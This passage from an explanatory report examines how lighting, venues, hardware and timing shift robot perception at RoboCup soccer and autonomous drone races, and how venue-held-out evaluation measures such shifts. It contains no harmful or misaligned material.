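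By 2019, the NimbRo team from Bonn had a deep network that found the ball, robots, goalposts and lines in one pass. Rodriguez and colleagues report that it detected 99.6% of the balls in their test images with no false detections. In the team's own trials, a robot could play in pitch darkness, and the network also worked in direct sunlight. The paper includes example images from these trials but no separate score for each kind of light. NimbRo won every contest in its class that year, but only under artificial light, so the competition did not test the network in darkness or sunlight. The training data also included images from the venue, which makes the result weaker evidence about unfamiliar halls.

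Trained detectors can still depend on the conditions in their training images. In Robohub's *Self-supervised learning for soccer ball detection and beyond* (2025), SPQR member Daniele Affinita said that the team's earlier models "were tailored for specific situations", whereas light, brightness and shadows differ between venues. SPQR took a new detector to RoboCup 2025, trained by a method that needs fewer labelled images. Affinita found it more robust under different lighting than the 2024 model. The interview contains no figures or examples of matches that the older models spoiled. His summary of several years' experience is useful as a description of the problem, but not as a measurement.

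Tuning by venue has not disappeared either. The Dutch Nao Team from Amsterdam still separated the field from other objects by colour in 2025. Jansen, Jansen and colleagues (2026), in *Team Report 2025*, calculate how green a pixel is as

g = G / (R + G + B)

where R, G and B are its red, green and blue values. If the light becomes half as strong, all three values halve and g stays the same. A change in the colour of the light does alter g, as the average carpet colours from Munich show. In sunshine they were (81, 190, 168), which gives g = 0.43. When a cloud covered the sun a few minutes later, they were (88, 149, 155), which gives 0.38. A threshold of 0.40 would therefore have lost the carpet. A threshold of 0.36 would have kept it in both cases, but with little margin, since pure white has a value of 0.33. Jansen and colleagues also adjusted the settings of their line detector for each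 field they played on.

### RoboCup 2025 and 2026

At RoboCup 2025 in Salvador, Brazil, one of the Standard Platform League's fields was in the entrance hall of the conference centre. The teams called it the outdoor field because sunlight could reach it, according to the captions in B-Human's *Photo gallery* (2025). B-Human won the league, and SPQR came fourth with its new detector. Both teams' vision systems may cope with sunlight, but the results do not show this because neither team reports how much sun fell on the field during its matches.

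The 2026 event in Incheon changed much more than the light. In the newly merged humanoid league, UT Austin (2026) counts 22 teams in the contest its robots entered, up from four the year before. Most of the differences that follow would matter even if the lamps in the hall matched those in the lab:

- **The ball.** All matches used the Adidas Trionda, the ball of that year's FIFA World Cup, as B-Human's *Photo gallery* (2026) shows.
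- **The robots.** The robots that Booster lent out were of two models, the K1 and the larger T1, as RoboCup (2026) announced. A team that brought two K1s could borrow up to three more, and so might play with more borrowed robots than its own.
- **The jerseys.** Each team had to submit two designs in solid colours, which should make the players easier to tell apart than the multicoloured jerseys allowed in 2017.

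When B-Human moved from the NAO to the Booster models, the change affected audio as well as vision. *Change Log 2026* (B-Human, 2026) explains that the network for detecting the referee's whistle was trained on audio sampled at 22 kHz, while the K1's microphones record at 16 kHz. The team therefore converts the audio before passing it to the network. This distribution shift came from new hardware rather than a new venue, and the team could correct it directly because it knew both sampling rates, whereas teams seldom know the difference in lighting between two halls so precisely.

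UT Austin Villa, the University of Texas at Austin's team, had tested mainly with its own two robots and had to borrow a third for the three-a-side matches. The borrowed robot had different cameras and firmware. The team spent much of the first two days adapting its programs to this robot and to the field, but does not say how much of that time went on the cameras and how much on the field. The field was larger and more open than the one at home, which exposed weaknesses in the robots' estimates of their own position and made the ball harder to find. The team came fourth, so the adaptation evidently worked well enough for most of its matches.

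The Hamburg Bit-Bots were playing with the Mini Pi Plus, a robot they had had for about four months, and a cancelled flight had shortened their set-up time. In *World Cup in Incheon* (2026), they report that the detector repeatedly mistook their own robots' feet for balls, and the robots' behaviour became unreliable. The feet were silver metal and looked like a soccer ball in the camera images.

The team first covered the feet with black tape, which significantly reduced the errors. It then took new pictures that included the feet, retrained the network and switched to a better detection model. Together, these measures solved the problem, and the Bit-Bots finished second in their division.

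The tape changed the look of the feet and nothing else about the robot's vision, and most of the errors went away, which is good evidence that the bare metal caused them. It is less clear whether the hall contributed, because the robot and the ball were both new and the light in Incheon was presumably different from that in Hamburg. To separate these causes, the team would have had to run the same detector on the same robot in both places. The team also reports only the combined effect of the later measures, so it is unclear which mattered most.

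A new robot can also make older training data unusable. Gutsche and Güldenstein (2026), in *Team Description Paper Hamburg Bit-Bots 2026*, mention an end-to-end policy the team had trained on recordings of its previous robots at earlier competitions. The team could not use the policy in 2026 because it had no recordings of matches with the new robot.

### Cameras that move in collisions

Gutsche and Güldenstein note that each robot's camera sits at a slightly different angle and that impacts shift it further, so teams need to recalibrate often. A student in their group has studied how a robot could recalibrate automatically from the field lines it sees.

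Robot Sports, a Dutch team in the Middle Size League, uses robots that view the field through a mirror on top of a tower. In *Robot Sports Team Description Paper 2026*, Peijnenburg, van Eijck and colleagues (2026) report that collisions with opponents tilted the tower during the 2025 world championship, which they place in Eindhoven. The robots' errors in estimating their own position grew during the tournament, but the team did not notice the problem until the tournament was over.

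A simple case suggests why a tilt is easy to miss. Suppose a robot's camera is 0.8 m above the ground, midway between two parallel lines that are each 4 m away. If the tower leans one degree towards one of them, one line appears to be 4.4 m away and the other 3.7 m. These distances add up to about 8.1 m, close to the true 8 m, so the lines still fit the robot's map of the field, but the robot places itself about 37 cm from its true position. The direction of this error rotates with the robot, and the result may look like clumsy play to a spectator.

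For 2026, Peijnenburg and colleagues added software that watches fixed points on the robot's own body and detects when they move from their expected positions in the image. They also made recalibration possible with one button press. The tilt probably hurt the team's performance in 2025, but they do not estimate by how much. They describe a different fault, the robots' repeated loss of the ball while dribbling, as the significant challenge of that tournament, and the team still finished fourth.

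### What a team's account can establish about cause

A team's logs and camera images, which spectators don't have, can show that a robot detected a ball where there was a foot, or that it miscalculated its own position on the field. There is therefore little reason to doubt a team's report that such an error happened. It is much harder to establish that the venue caused the error or that the error decided a match.

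Röfer and colleagues used radio messages recorded between robots at RoboCup 2016 to work out how recently any player on a team had seen the ball. The robots of their own team, B-Human, appeared to see it less well in the daylight of the glass hall than indoors. Röfer and colleagues attributed this to the robots' walking, and concluded that the good light in the glass hall had helped their vision. The robots walked slowly on the artificial grass and often fell, so on average they were further from the ball, and a distant ball is harder to detect. B-Human scored 18 goals outdoors, one more than its seven competitors together, but lost the outdoor final, which it blames on its walking.

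The penalties at that event are just as hard to interpret. Referees penalised each team an average of 35 times for robots leaving the field, or nearly six times per game. B-Human received two such penalties and, after checking its logs and video, attributed both to human error. Röfer and colleagues suggest that other teams' robots may have lost track of their own position or chased something outside the field that they mistook for a ball. Both are failures of perception or of the software that depends on it, but the count does not separate the two, and either can happen without a change in lighting.

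The recent accounts contain no clear case of a match lost because of light. SPQR lists light and shadow as a general difficulty. Bit-Bots found the teams with more powerful robots the hardest to beat and lost the final to one of them. UT Austin attributes its opening defeat to strong defending that never gave its striker a clear shot. These explanations are plausible, but teams can only report the causes they notice, and Peijnenburg and colleagues overlooked a tilted camera for a whole tournament. Teams could also miss the effect of bad light if it weakened a detector only slightly in every game.

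The published record also favours teams that did well. Under the 2017 rules, up to ten teams could qualify automatically for the next year's contest, eight of them by reaching the quarter-finals. To keep their place, they had to publish a research report and release code. Teams that went out early had no such obligation, so if some of them lost because their vision systems did not work well in the hall, the details are less likely to have been published.

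## Case reports from drone races and other robot contests

A racing drone can seldom look again for a gate it failed to detect, whereas a soccer robot that loses the ball can stop and search for it. On the Abu Dhabi course of April 2025, the gates were about 15 metres apart on average, so a drone flying at 20 m/s reached a new one about every 0.75 seconds. Each opening was 1.5 metres wide and the drone about 30 centimetres, which left about 60 centimetres on either side if the drone was centred.

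Early races were much slower. The top speed at the first contest between autonomous drones, held at the robotics conference IROS in 2016, was 0.6 m/s according to *MonoRace* (Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues, 2026). Light was already a problem at those speeds. According to *DeepPilot*, a paper on a neural network for racing drones, teams used conventional image processing to find the gates in 2016 and 2017. Deep learning became more prominent in 2018 because it coped better with varying light. RoboCup teams gave up colour tables at around the same time.

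### The hall in Abu Dhabi

The Abu Dhabi Autonomous Racing League and the Drone Champions League held their race on 11 and 12 April 2025. A team from Delft University of Technology won the main time trial. Its drones then won a knockout tournament in which they raced three human world champions. DeGeurin (2026), in *An AI-racing drone beat the best humans and set a world record*, writes that no drone flown by AI had defeated a human pilot at an international race before. DeGeurin dates the race to November 2025, but the competing teams' papers give April.

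Bahnam and colleagues, the Delft team, describe an indoor hall of 100 by 30 metres with 11 square gates. Each run was two laps. At one point the drone had to fly through a gate and then dive back through another directly beneath it, a manoeuvre called a split-S.

The organisers supplied identical drones, each with one rolling-shutter camera and an inertial measurement unit (IMU), a chip that measures acceleration and rotation. Teams could not use any external positioning system, and the organisers did not let them measure the track precisely, so each drone had to work out its position from its own camera and IMU.

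A team from the Korean institute KAIST took third place in the time trial. In *Drift-Corrected Monocular VIO and Perception-Aware Planning for Autonomous Drone Racing*, Azhari, Han and colleagues (2025) report that teams had ten days of practice before the event, usually with 30 to 60 minutes a day on the track. Featureless matte curtains surrounded the course, so the gates were almost the only landmarks.

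The teams flew identical drones in the same hall, which removes some of the differences that complicate the soccer reports. But each team chose its own software, training images and camera exposure, and could change all of them during the practice days.

### How the winning drone saw the gates

The Delft system, MonoRace, keeps perception and control separate:

1. The camera takes 90 images a second. From the drone's estimated position, a program predicts where the gates should appear and selects the part of the image with the two nearest visible ones.
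2. A network called GateNet marks which pixels belong to a gate.
3. Another program fits straight lines to the edges of the marked area and takes their crossings as the gate's corners. It rejects corners that do not fit the prediction.
4. From the corners and a map of the gates, the software calculates where the drone is. A Kalman filter combines this with the IMU readings.
5. A small policy, with three layers of 64 neurons, turns the estimated position, speed and orientation into motor commands 500 times a second.

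A change in the light can affect this policy only through the position estimate, as with the modular soccer robots. Steps 1 and 3 also depend on that estimate, so if it is badly wrong, the program may select a part of the image without a gate and lose the chance to correct the error.

The team trained GateNet on 3,500 synthetic images for every 500 real ones. They made the synthetic images by pasting pictures of gates onto photographs of places such as warehouses, parking lots and empty halls. They then added noise and blur, and changed the hue, saturation and brightness of the gate and the background independently so that the network could not rely on one fixed combination of the two. The team wanted the network to work in new places without further labelling.

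GateNet evidently worked well enough to win. Bahnam and colleagues do not compare it with a network trained without the colour changes, so it is unclear how much those changes contributed. They also do not say how many of the real images came from the competition hall.

On the fastest successful flight, the software found enough corners to calculate a position in 963 of 1,620 frames, or 59%. For the remaining frames, the filter estimated the position from IMU readings. A drone can therefore win a race even if its software misses gates in some frames, provided that the gaps are short and the IMU works.

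### Success rates and the simulator's forecast

Bahnam and colleagues trained six versions of the policy and named each after its fastest time in seconds. They report results for all their competition flights and for 100 simulated flights of each version.

| Controller | Average speed in successful real flights | Successful real flights | Success in simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| M16 | 20.0 m/s | 1 of 4 (25%) | 94% |
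| M17 | 19.1 m/s | 5 of 7 (71%) | 86% |
| M18 | 17.9 m/s | 8 of 12 (67%) | 86% |
| M19 | 17.2 m/s | 5 of 7 (71%) | 100% |
| M22 | 15.6 m/s | 7 of 9 (78%) | 98% |
| M23 | 14.4 m/s | 38 of 43 (88%) | 100% |

At the simulated crash rates, the 82 real flights in the hall would have produced about three failures, but there were 18. The simulator predicted times much better. M23 averaged 23.8 seconds in simulation and 23.7 in the hall.

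Bahnam and colleagues explain that the simulator did not accurately model errors in the vision-based position estimates, which occasionally caused real crashes. The simulator did vary the drone's physical properties, such as drag and motor response, by up to 30%. Tests in such a simulator can show whether a policy copes with a weak motor, but not whether a gate is hard to see.

Vision did not cause all the extra failures, however. Most of M23's five failures were related to development or hardware, and both of M17's crashes came from the IMU. The paper does not give a separate cause for each of the other 11.

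The comparison between controllers is also rough. With one success in four flights, M16's true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 81%. For M23 the range is about 75% to 96%. The team also used the controllers for different purposes, racing M16 against the human pilots and using its safer controllers to check a drone after a crash or repair.

Even the tournament results are a poor guide to how well a drone flew. M16 won its semi-final in 16.59 seconds, but the official results list no finishing time for M16 or its human opponent in the final, although the Delft team won the title.

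### Why the Delft drones crashed

The IMU could measure accelerations up to 16 times gravity (16 g). The fastest controllers produced up to 7 g of thrust, and vibration and sensor noise pushed the readings past the limit. Above 16 g, the sensor gave inconsistent values, some of them extremely wrong, instead of staying at 16 g. The Kalman filter then lost track of the drone's position, mostly during the split-S.

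The team added a check that compares each measured acceleration with the one a model of the drone predicts. If they differ by more than 22 m/s², the filter uses the prediction and gives more weight to the camera. M17 completed two of four flights before this change and all three flights after it. Three successes would be weak evidence by themselves, since a drone that crashes half the time has a one in eight chance of completing three flights in a row. The case is much stronger because the team also replayed the recorded data from a flight that had ended in a crash, and the corrected filter followed the drone's true path into the gate while the original filter did not.

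Another fault came from the long camera cables the organisers had fitted, which bent under high thrust and sometimes touched other electronics. The resulting interference put purple bars across the image, shifted parts of it vertically or left old pixels at the top. It corrupted between 8% and 75% of the images in each of ten recorded flights. Two of these flights ended in crashes. In one, the camera failed completely. In the other, three quarters of the images were corrupt, and the drone flew more than 25 metres without a valid one, passing through one gate before hitting the next.

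Images with purple bars differ from those used to train a gate detector, so this was also a distribution shift, although a cable caused it and it would have happened under any lighting. GateNet found no gates in the corrupted areas. This failure is fairly harmless because the filter can bridge a missed gate for a while, whereas a false detection would pull the position estimate in the wrong direction. One drone completed both laps with half of its images corrupted.

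The camera was on a flexible mount, and its angle also often changed slightly after an impact or repair, as happens to soccer robots after a collision. At 10 metres, a two-degree error moves a gate's apparent position by 35 centimetres, more than half of the drone's margin.

The calibration equipment at the event was not precise enough to correct this, so after a crash the team flew the course with a safe controller and recorded the camera images. A program then adjusted the assumed camera angles until the predicted gates overlapped as closely as possible with the gates GateNet had detected. To test the method, the team started from angles two degrees off in each direction. The overlap rose from 0.64 to 0.78, where 1 is a perfect match, and the angles came within about one degree of a separate calibration. The method needs a working gate detector because it uses GateNet's output as the reference.

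Bahnam and colleagues attribute none of their crashes to the light in the hall.

### A gate detector that was unreliable at first

The KAIST team had more trouble with its vision in the same hall. Azhari and colleagues write that their gate detector was initially unreliable at the final because they had set a very short exposure to reduce motion blur, and the darker images made gates harder to detect. They also attribute the problem to the hall's appearance, which was very different from that of the tracks where they had collected their training images.

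The detector was a YOLO network that also found each gate's four inner corners. The team had taken the usual precautions during training, varying contrast and brightness at random and adding blur. It fixed the camera's exposure and gain, which kept the images consistent but meant the camera did not compensate for a dim scene.

The short exposure was a compromise between the gate detector, which works better in bright images, and visual-inertial odometry (VIO), which needs sharp ones. VIO estimates the drone's movement by tracking details from one image to the next and combining them with IMU readings. Its small errors add up over a flight, and the drone can correct them only when it recognises a gate at a known place.

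In three flights by the team on the final track, the typical position error was about 1.25 metres with VIO alone and 0.53 metres when gate detections were used to correct it. An error of 1.25 metres is twice the clearance on either side of a drone passing through a gate, so a detector that often missed gates would have made a crash likely, even if it never reported a gate in the wrong place.

During the practice sessions, the team collected images in the hall, added them to its training data and adjusted other settings. Its performance became reliable enough to take third place, averaging 9.5 m/s in the final. The training set eventually held 2,000 hand-labelled images.

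This is the clearest report of distribution shift from the race. The team saw its detector do badly in the new hall, gave a plausible explanation and improved the result with images from the venue. But Azhari and colleagues do not give a detection rate for the first day, so the size of the drop is unknown. Readers also cannot separate the effect of the short exposure from that of the unfamiliar hall, or the effect of the new images from that of the other adjustments.

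The two teams' reports are not enough to conclude that Delft's synthetic images prepared a network better than KAIST's real ones, because the teams used different networks and may have used different exposures. The KAIST team says that its detector performed poorly at first. The Delft team does not describe its first day, so GateNet may have needed some adjustment too.

Not every KAIST failure involved perception. In its second attempt at the final, the team raised the target speed to 14 m/s, which it had never tested. The first runs were slow because the controller's sampling time was wrong. After the team fixed this, the drone flew its first lap a second faster than before and then hit the 12th gate in a sharp turn. Its average distance from the planned path had grown from 35 to 46 centimetres.

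### Sunlight in a hangar

TII Racing, a team from the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi, tested its drone in a hangar at all hours of the day, so the sunlight coming through the windows varied a lot. *On Your Own* (Bosello, Pinzarrone et al., 2025) compares the team's drone with the world-class pilot Minchan Kim on the same course. The team's drone crashed four times in 45 laps, and Kim crashed twice in 63. Three of the team's crashes were collisions with Kim's drone.

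Before flying in the hangar, the team took pictures there and used them to retrain the part of the network that finds gate corners, so that it could handle the sunlight. The study tested whether the position estimates and flight control would work without external tracking, and it allowed the vision system to be trained on images from the site. The four crashes are therefore weak evidence of how the original detector would have performed there.

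Bosello and colleagues later flew the drone in two public demonstrations in 2024, at the IROS conference and outdoors at the Abu Dhabi Grand Prix. For these venues they used only 80 additional images, new exposure and gain settings, and new flight paths. The drone beat a professional pilot at both. This suggests that a detector with good earlier training may need very little data from a new site. The team reports no flights without the 80 images, so it is unclear whether the detector needed them.

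TII Racing met Kim again in January 2026, in the final of the second Abu Dhabi season. They were level at four wins each when the team's drone clipped a gate in the deciding heat and could not recover. Dajani (2026), in *Human edges AI in dramatic drone racing finale in Abu Dhabi*, quotes the team's researcher Aaesha Al Shehhi, who said that lighting that a drone has not trained for can affect its camera, and that air disturbed by a nearby drone can affect its sensors. She was speaking about such drones in general, and Dajani does not say why this one hit the gate.

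### What Swift's developers said about light

In the best-known earlier result in drone racing, Swift, a drone from the University of Zurich, won 15 of 25 races against three human champions on an indoor track. Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues (2023), in *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning*, warn that its perception system assumes the surroundings look as they did during training and can fail if they don't, for instance because the lighting has changed. Human pilots cope well with changes in lighting.

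Swift also depended on its track for its model of perception errors. Its developers recorded flights there with a motion-capture system, which measured the drone's true position. They built the model from the differences between true and estimated positions, then trained the policy further in a simulation that included those errors. Because the errors depend on the environment, the sensors and the track, a new hall could make the model wrong even if the gate detector still found every gate.

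Kaufmann and colleagues proposed training both the detector and the error model in more varied conditions, but they did not test Swift under changed light. Their warning is therefore a judgement, though they knew the system well and had no obvious reason to exaggerate its weaknesses. It does not show how large a change Swift could have tolerated.

Swift lost ten races. Four ended in a collision with the opponent and four in a collision with a gate, and in the other two Swift was slower. Kaufmann and colleagues do not say what caused the gate collisions. A poor position estimate or an overly tight turn could have caused them, so the losses do not show whether Swift's perception failed.

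### Sensor delay in the Illinois drone

A drone can detect a gate correctly and still go wrong if the timing of the detection is uncertain. A team from the University of Illinois travelled to Abu Dhabi in October 2025 for a qualifying stage of the second season. Its software worked in the first tests and in manual flights on the organisers' drone, but team adviser Sayan Mitra said the delays in its sensor data varied too much (Smith, 2025, *Illinois team looks forward to future after Abu Dhabi Autonomous Drone competition*). The drone crashed in an autonomous test flight. The team tried to improve the calibration but ran out of time and did not qualify.

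If a drone flies at 15 m/s and its software treats an image as 20 milliseconds newer than it is, the estimated position is 30 centimetres behind the true one. Turning makes the error worse, because a drone rotating at 500 degrees per second turns ten degrees in those 20 milliseconds, which shifts the apparent position of a gate 10 metres away by about 1.8 metres.

Software can correct for a delay that stays constant. In a simulation where images arrived 17 milliseconds late, Bahnam and colleagues reduced the typical position error from 29 to 10 centimetres by matching each image to the moment the camera took it. A varying delay is harder to correct, because the software needs the correct time for every image. Standard camera software records the time when an image reaches the processing queue, which can include an unpredictable delay, so Azhari and colleagues wrote their own program to record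 when the camera captured each frame.

The Illinois team had built its own drone to the same specification before it travelled, so switching drones may have contributed. Mitra's explanation is plausible, but Smith's article includes no flight data. The article also mentions that the team had connected existing software libraries with improvised code, which could have caused irregular delays on any drone. The account does not mention the hall's lighting or appearance.

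### The AI Grand Prix

In Abu Dhabi, the Delft and KAIST drones carried a map of the gates and could compare each detection with a gate's expected position. The AI Grand Prix, a contest that the US defence company Anduril started in 2026, made this harder. Nobody knew in advance exactly where the gates would stand at the semi-final in California, according to Brejlová's *Z tisíců týmů až mezi deset nejlepších*.

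Without a map to rule out a "gate" that appears where none should be, a program has to decide from the image alone and might mistake a bright window frame for a gate. The Czech team Remānguys responded cautiously. Its drone looked for one gate, approached it, flew through slowly and only then looked for the next. A Kazakh team flew at full speed and smashed its drone into the first gate. Brejlová attributes the crash to a risky strategy and does not mention a fault in the drone's vision.

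About 3,000 teams entered the contest. After two virtual rounds, 15 reached California, and ten of those qualified for the final in Ohio. Remānguys came ninth. Success in the virtual rounds evidently did not guarantee a clean flight in a real hall. The move from virtual to real flight changed the images, the aerodynamics and the electronics at once, so the semi-final results do not show which change caused the most trouble.

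The final will be a weaker test of how drones perform in unfamiliar surroundings than the semi-final, because AI Grand Prix's *Official Rules* let finalists train and refine their software on the final course before race day. But all teams use the same model of drone and may not modify it, so better cameras cannot explain a win.

Drone Champions League, a partner in the contest, originally announced the final for November 2026 in Columbus. When Brejlová's article appeared that month, the final was still just under a month away, and no result had been published as of early December.

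### Picking, rescue, driving and school contests

In some contests, the objects change more than the lighting does. In the Amazon Picking Challenge, which began in 2015, robots had to take particular products from the bins of a warehouse shelf. Shiny packaging reflected the lamps above it, and the backs of the bins were in shadow. In 2017 the organisers also revealed half of the products only shortly before each run, so every team had to recognise products that were absent from its original training data. A failed pick does not always indicate a perception error, because a robot can recognise a product correctly and then lose its grip on it.

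The robots in the DARPA Subterranean Challenge, which a US defence research agency ran until 2021, searched tunnels and caves for objects such as backpacks. They carried their own lamps, which gave them some control over the light, but dust or fog can scatter lamplight back into the camera. To score, a team had to name the right kind of object and place it within five metres of its true position. A team could therefore miss a point because the detector had failed or because the robot was lost.

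In the AI Driving Olympics, small cars followed the lanes of a model town. Teams' programs ran first in simulation and then on real cars. If a program stayed in its lane in simulation but left it on the real track, the cause could have been the new images, the real wheels and motors, or both.

Botball, a school robot contest, gives a simpler example of the effect of light. A robot starts when a lamp beside the table comes on, so teams calibrate its light sensor at the table and shield it from other light. If the sensor reads 20 with the lamp off and 80 with it on, a team might set the threshold at 50. Sunlight that added 40 to both readings would then start the robot before the lamp came on. A detector with a badly placed confidence threshold has the same fault, although the Botball start involves no learned perception.

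In the FIRST Tech Challenge, another school contest, robots locate themselves using printed black-and-white markers. The contest's guidance addresses markers washed out by sunlight. A bright reflection can clip the white and black squares to the same value, erasing the pattern. A shorter exposure can restore it if the reflection is not too strong.

Falls are the most visible failures in contests for humanoid robots, but their causes are easy to misread. Many robots fell at the 2015 DARPA Robotics Challenge finals in California, where they drove a vehicle, opened a door and climbed stairs outdoors under the remote control of human operators. A robot may fall because it misjudged the height of a step, but also because a joint failed, the ground gave way or an operator sent the wrong command. A video of a robot falling at the 2026 World Humanoid Robot Games is therefore not evidence of a perception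 failure unless the team or the organisers have traced the fall to perception.

### Failures by stated cause

The table sorts failures by the cause each source gives. It includes two cases from RoboCup 2016 because the racing reports have no example of a loss of balance.

| Kind of cause | Event and team | What happened | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perception shift | Abu Dhabi, April 2025, KAIST | Gate detector unreliable at first, in dark images and an unfamiliar hall | Azhari and colleagues |
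| Hardware | Abu Dhabi, April 2025, Delft | Accelerometer went past its limit and caused several crashes, including both of M17's | Bahnam and colleagues |
| Hardware | Abu Dhabi, April 2025, Delft | Interference from a cable corrupted images; two crashes | Bahnam and colleagues |
| Timing | Abu Dhabi, October 2025, Illinois | Varying sensor delay; crash in a test flight | Smith |
| Balance | RoboCup 2016, B-Human | Poor walking on artificial grass; lost the outdoor final | Röfer and colleagues |
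| Operator error | RoboCup 2016, B-Human | Two penalties for leaving the field | Röfer and colleagues |
| Operator error | Abu Dhabi, April 2025, KAIST | Wrong sampling time in the controller; slow runs | Azhari and colleagues |
| Collision with another drone | Abu Dhabi, April 2025, Delft | Third place in the race between four drones | Bahnam and colleagues |
| Collision with another drone | Hangar tests, TII Racing | Three of four crashes | Bosello and colleagues |
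| Not stated | Abu Dhabi, January 2026, TII Racing | Clipped a gate in the deciding heat | Dajani |
| Not stated | Zurich, Swift | Four races lost by hitting a gate | Kaufmann and colleagues |

The number of rows for each cause does not measure how common that cause is. Some failures fit more than one category. The KAIST team's dark images, for example, resulted partly from its decision to use a short exposure. The faulty cable was a hardware problem, but it caused the failure by affecting the camera images.

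### The limits of case reports

A case report describes what happened at a venue but not what would have happened without the change. To find out whether the hall caused KAIST's early trouble, the team would have needed to test the same detector at home and in Abu Dhabi, with both a short and a longer exposure in each place. If detection had fallen only with the short exposure, and equally in both places, the hall would not have been the cause. A competing team with 30 to 60 minutes of track time a day has no reason to run such tests, and it makes sense for the team to change everything that might help.

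Recorded data can supply part of the missing comparison. Bahnam and colleagues could run two filters on the same flight because they had saved its sensor readings. Similarly, a team could keep an unchanged copy of the detector it brought from home and later run it on labelled images from the venue. That would measure the drop in accuracy without using any track time, although it would not show how the drone would have flown with those detections.

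Speed also complicates matters because it changes several things at once. A faster drone vibrates more, and its images have more motion blur. The same delay produces a larger position error, and the software has fewer images in which to find the next gate. When M16 fails more often than M23, any of these effects may be responsible, and some crashes may happen only when two of them combine. A slightly dark image, for example, might cause a collision at 20 m/s but not at 10 m/s.

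As in soccer, published accounts come mostly from successful teams. Fourteen teams flew in the quarter-final of the April time trial, and the detailed papers by Bahnam and Azhari describe the systems that came first and third. The Illinois account is an exception, but it is a short university news article.

Some causes of failure are also easier to find than others. An accelerometer reading past its limit is obvious in the log, and a purple bar across an image is hard to miss. A detector that places a gate's corners a few pixels off leaves no such obvious sign, particularly in a hall without an external system to record the drone's true position. Case reports therefore probably overrepresent broken hardware relative to small errors in perception.

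## Measurements on images recorded at several venues

A team can use recorded images to compare venues without moving a robot. It marks where the ball is in images from several venues, runs a detector on them and counts how many balls the detector finds at each venue. Other researchers can repeat the test with a different detector on the same images. The result depends heavily on which images the detector was trained on.

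### How the split changes the score

Suppose a team has 500 images from its lab and 500 from each of three competition halls, with one ball in every image. In a random split, the team shuffles the 2,000 images, trains on 1,600 and tests on the other 400, about 100 from each place. In a leave-one-venue-out test, it trains on the images from three places and tests on the 500 from the fourth. It repeats this until it has left out each place once.

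| Place | Balls found, random split | Balls found when the place is left out of training |
|---|---|---|
| Lab | 97 of 100 | 460 of 500 (92%) |
| Hall A | 96 of 100 | 440 of 500 (88%) |
| Hall B | 95 of 100 | 425 of 500 (85%) |
| Hall C | 92 of 100 | 315 of 500 (63%) |
| All | 380 of 400 (95%) | 1,640 of 2,000 (82%) |

The 95% is a fair estimate for another image from a hall the detector was trained on, but 82% is a better estimate for the first morning in a new hall.

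Near-duplicate images can explain part of the difference. If the images come from video, shuffling may put one frame in the training set and the next, taken a thirtieth of a second later, in the test set. Even if the images were taken further apart in time, a random split leaves the same lamps, carpet and walls in both sets.

The random split is still useful for interpreting the low score in Hall C. A detector trained on some of that hall's images finds 92% of the balls there, so difficult images, such as those with a distant ball, explain little of the drop to 63%.

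The average of 82% also has a wide margin of error, because the 2,000 images come from only four venues. A rough calculation from the four venues' scores, which range from 63% to 92%, gives a margin of about 21 percentage points either way. If the images were independent, the margin would be about 1.7 points. Adding images from the same venues would hardly reduce it, so the team would need to record at more venues.

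Koh and colleagues built the WILDS collection to measure how models perform on data that differs from their training data. One of its datasets has 203,029 photos from 323 wildlife cameras, and the test photos come from cameras that supplied none of the training photos. In all ten datasets, models trained in the standard way did substantially worse on the shifted data, partly because Koh and colleagues looked for datasets with such a drop. They also list some shifts that caused no drop, including a change of location in a dataset for recognising objects from cars. A team therefore has to measure whether a new venue affects its detector.

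### Recordings from robot soccer

Robot soccer teams have had suitable recordings for years but have seldom used them to compare perception between venues. *Addressing the non-functional requirements of computer vision systems* compares only the processing time of an old and a new vision system, using 9,000 frames from two recordings in a lab and three at RoboCup. The new system averaged 12.5 milliseconds per frame and the old one 19.4.

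On the most difficult recording, poor light and image quality made some objects impossible to classify correctly. Both systems ran fastest on this recording, possibly because they recognised fewer patches of colour and so had less to process. The new system needed only 7.2 milliseconds per frame. The times therefore do not show how much accuracy either system lost at RoboCup.

In *ROBO*, Szemenyei and Estivill-Castro (2019) measured the accuracy of their network for the NAO robot, which detects balls, line crossings, goalposts and other robots. They collected about 710 real images from the RoboCup venues of 2017 and 2018, an outdoor venue in Melbourne and a lab in Brisbane, and split them at random into about 550 for training and 160 for testing. The network reached a mean average precision (mAP) of 84 out of 100. This score, averaged over the kinds of object, rises when a detector finds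 more objects and falls when it makes false detections. A detection counted as correct if its centre was within 32 pixels of the true one.

Because the split was random, the figure of 84 estimates performance at those four locations, not at a new one. A stricter test could have used the same images, with three locations for training and the fourth for testing.

Szemenyei and Estivill-Castro measured a different shift, from computer-generated images of a soccer field to real ones. A network trained on the computer-generated images scored 89 on other images of that kind but only 19.6 on real ones. After they retrained the first three layers, which hold 0.3% of the network's parameters, the score on real images rose to 83.7. Early layers respond to simple features such as edges and colours, so the network had probably failed mostly because real images look different, rather than because real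 balls and goalposts have different shapes. However, the other layers also changed during retraining, at a tenth of the learning rate, and may account for some of the improvement.

The test in *Rhoban Football Club* has the same weakness, because its arbitrary split mixed lab and competition images. The team had varied the lab's brightness and the camera's shutter speed and white balance, so the lab images covered more conditions than one room normally would. Training only on the lab images and testing on the roughly 360 from RoboCup would have measured the shift directly.

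A random split is reasonable if a team only wants the best possible detector. Rhoban, which scored 95 goals and conceded two in 2023, had little reason to withhold its competition images from training. But it could have withheld them at first to measure the shift, then trained the final detector on all its images.

### A test that kept whole arenas apart

Even a small dataset is enough for the stricter test of evaluating a detector on venues that were not used to develop it. Van Zandycke and De Vleeschouwer (2019), in *Real-time CNN-based Segmentation Architecture for Ball Detection in a Single View Setup*, used 280 scenes from professional basketball games in 30 arenas. They divided the scenes into seven groups of about 40, with no arena in more than one group, and tested on each group in turn after developing the detector on the other six.

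The detector found the ball in 66% of the scenes and made 0.33 false detections per scene. It could report at most one ball per scene, so these figures mean it reported a ball in nearly every scene and was wrong about a third of the time. A general-purpose detector trained to recognise balls in everyday photos largely failed on the same scenes. After retraining on basketball images, it came within about 5% of the specialised detector.

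The specialised network also received the difference between two successive images. The cameras did not move, so subtracting one image from the next removed most of the arena's background. This improved detection, for example where the ball barely stood out from the background. A walking robot would have to correct for its own movement before subtracting the images.

Unfamiliar arenas cannot explain all of the missing third, because players often held the ball or partly hid it. The 66% is a realistic estimate for a new arena. Van Zandycke and De Vleeschouwer did not test a random split, so their result does not show how much better the detector would have done in a familiar arena.

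### Doors by day and by night

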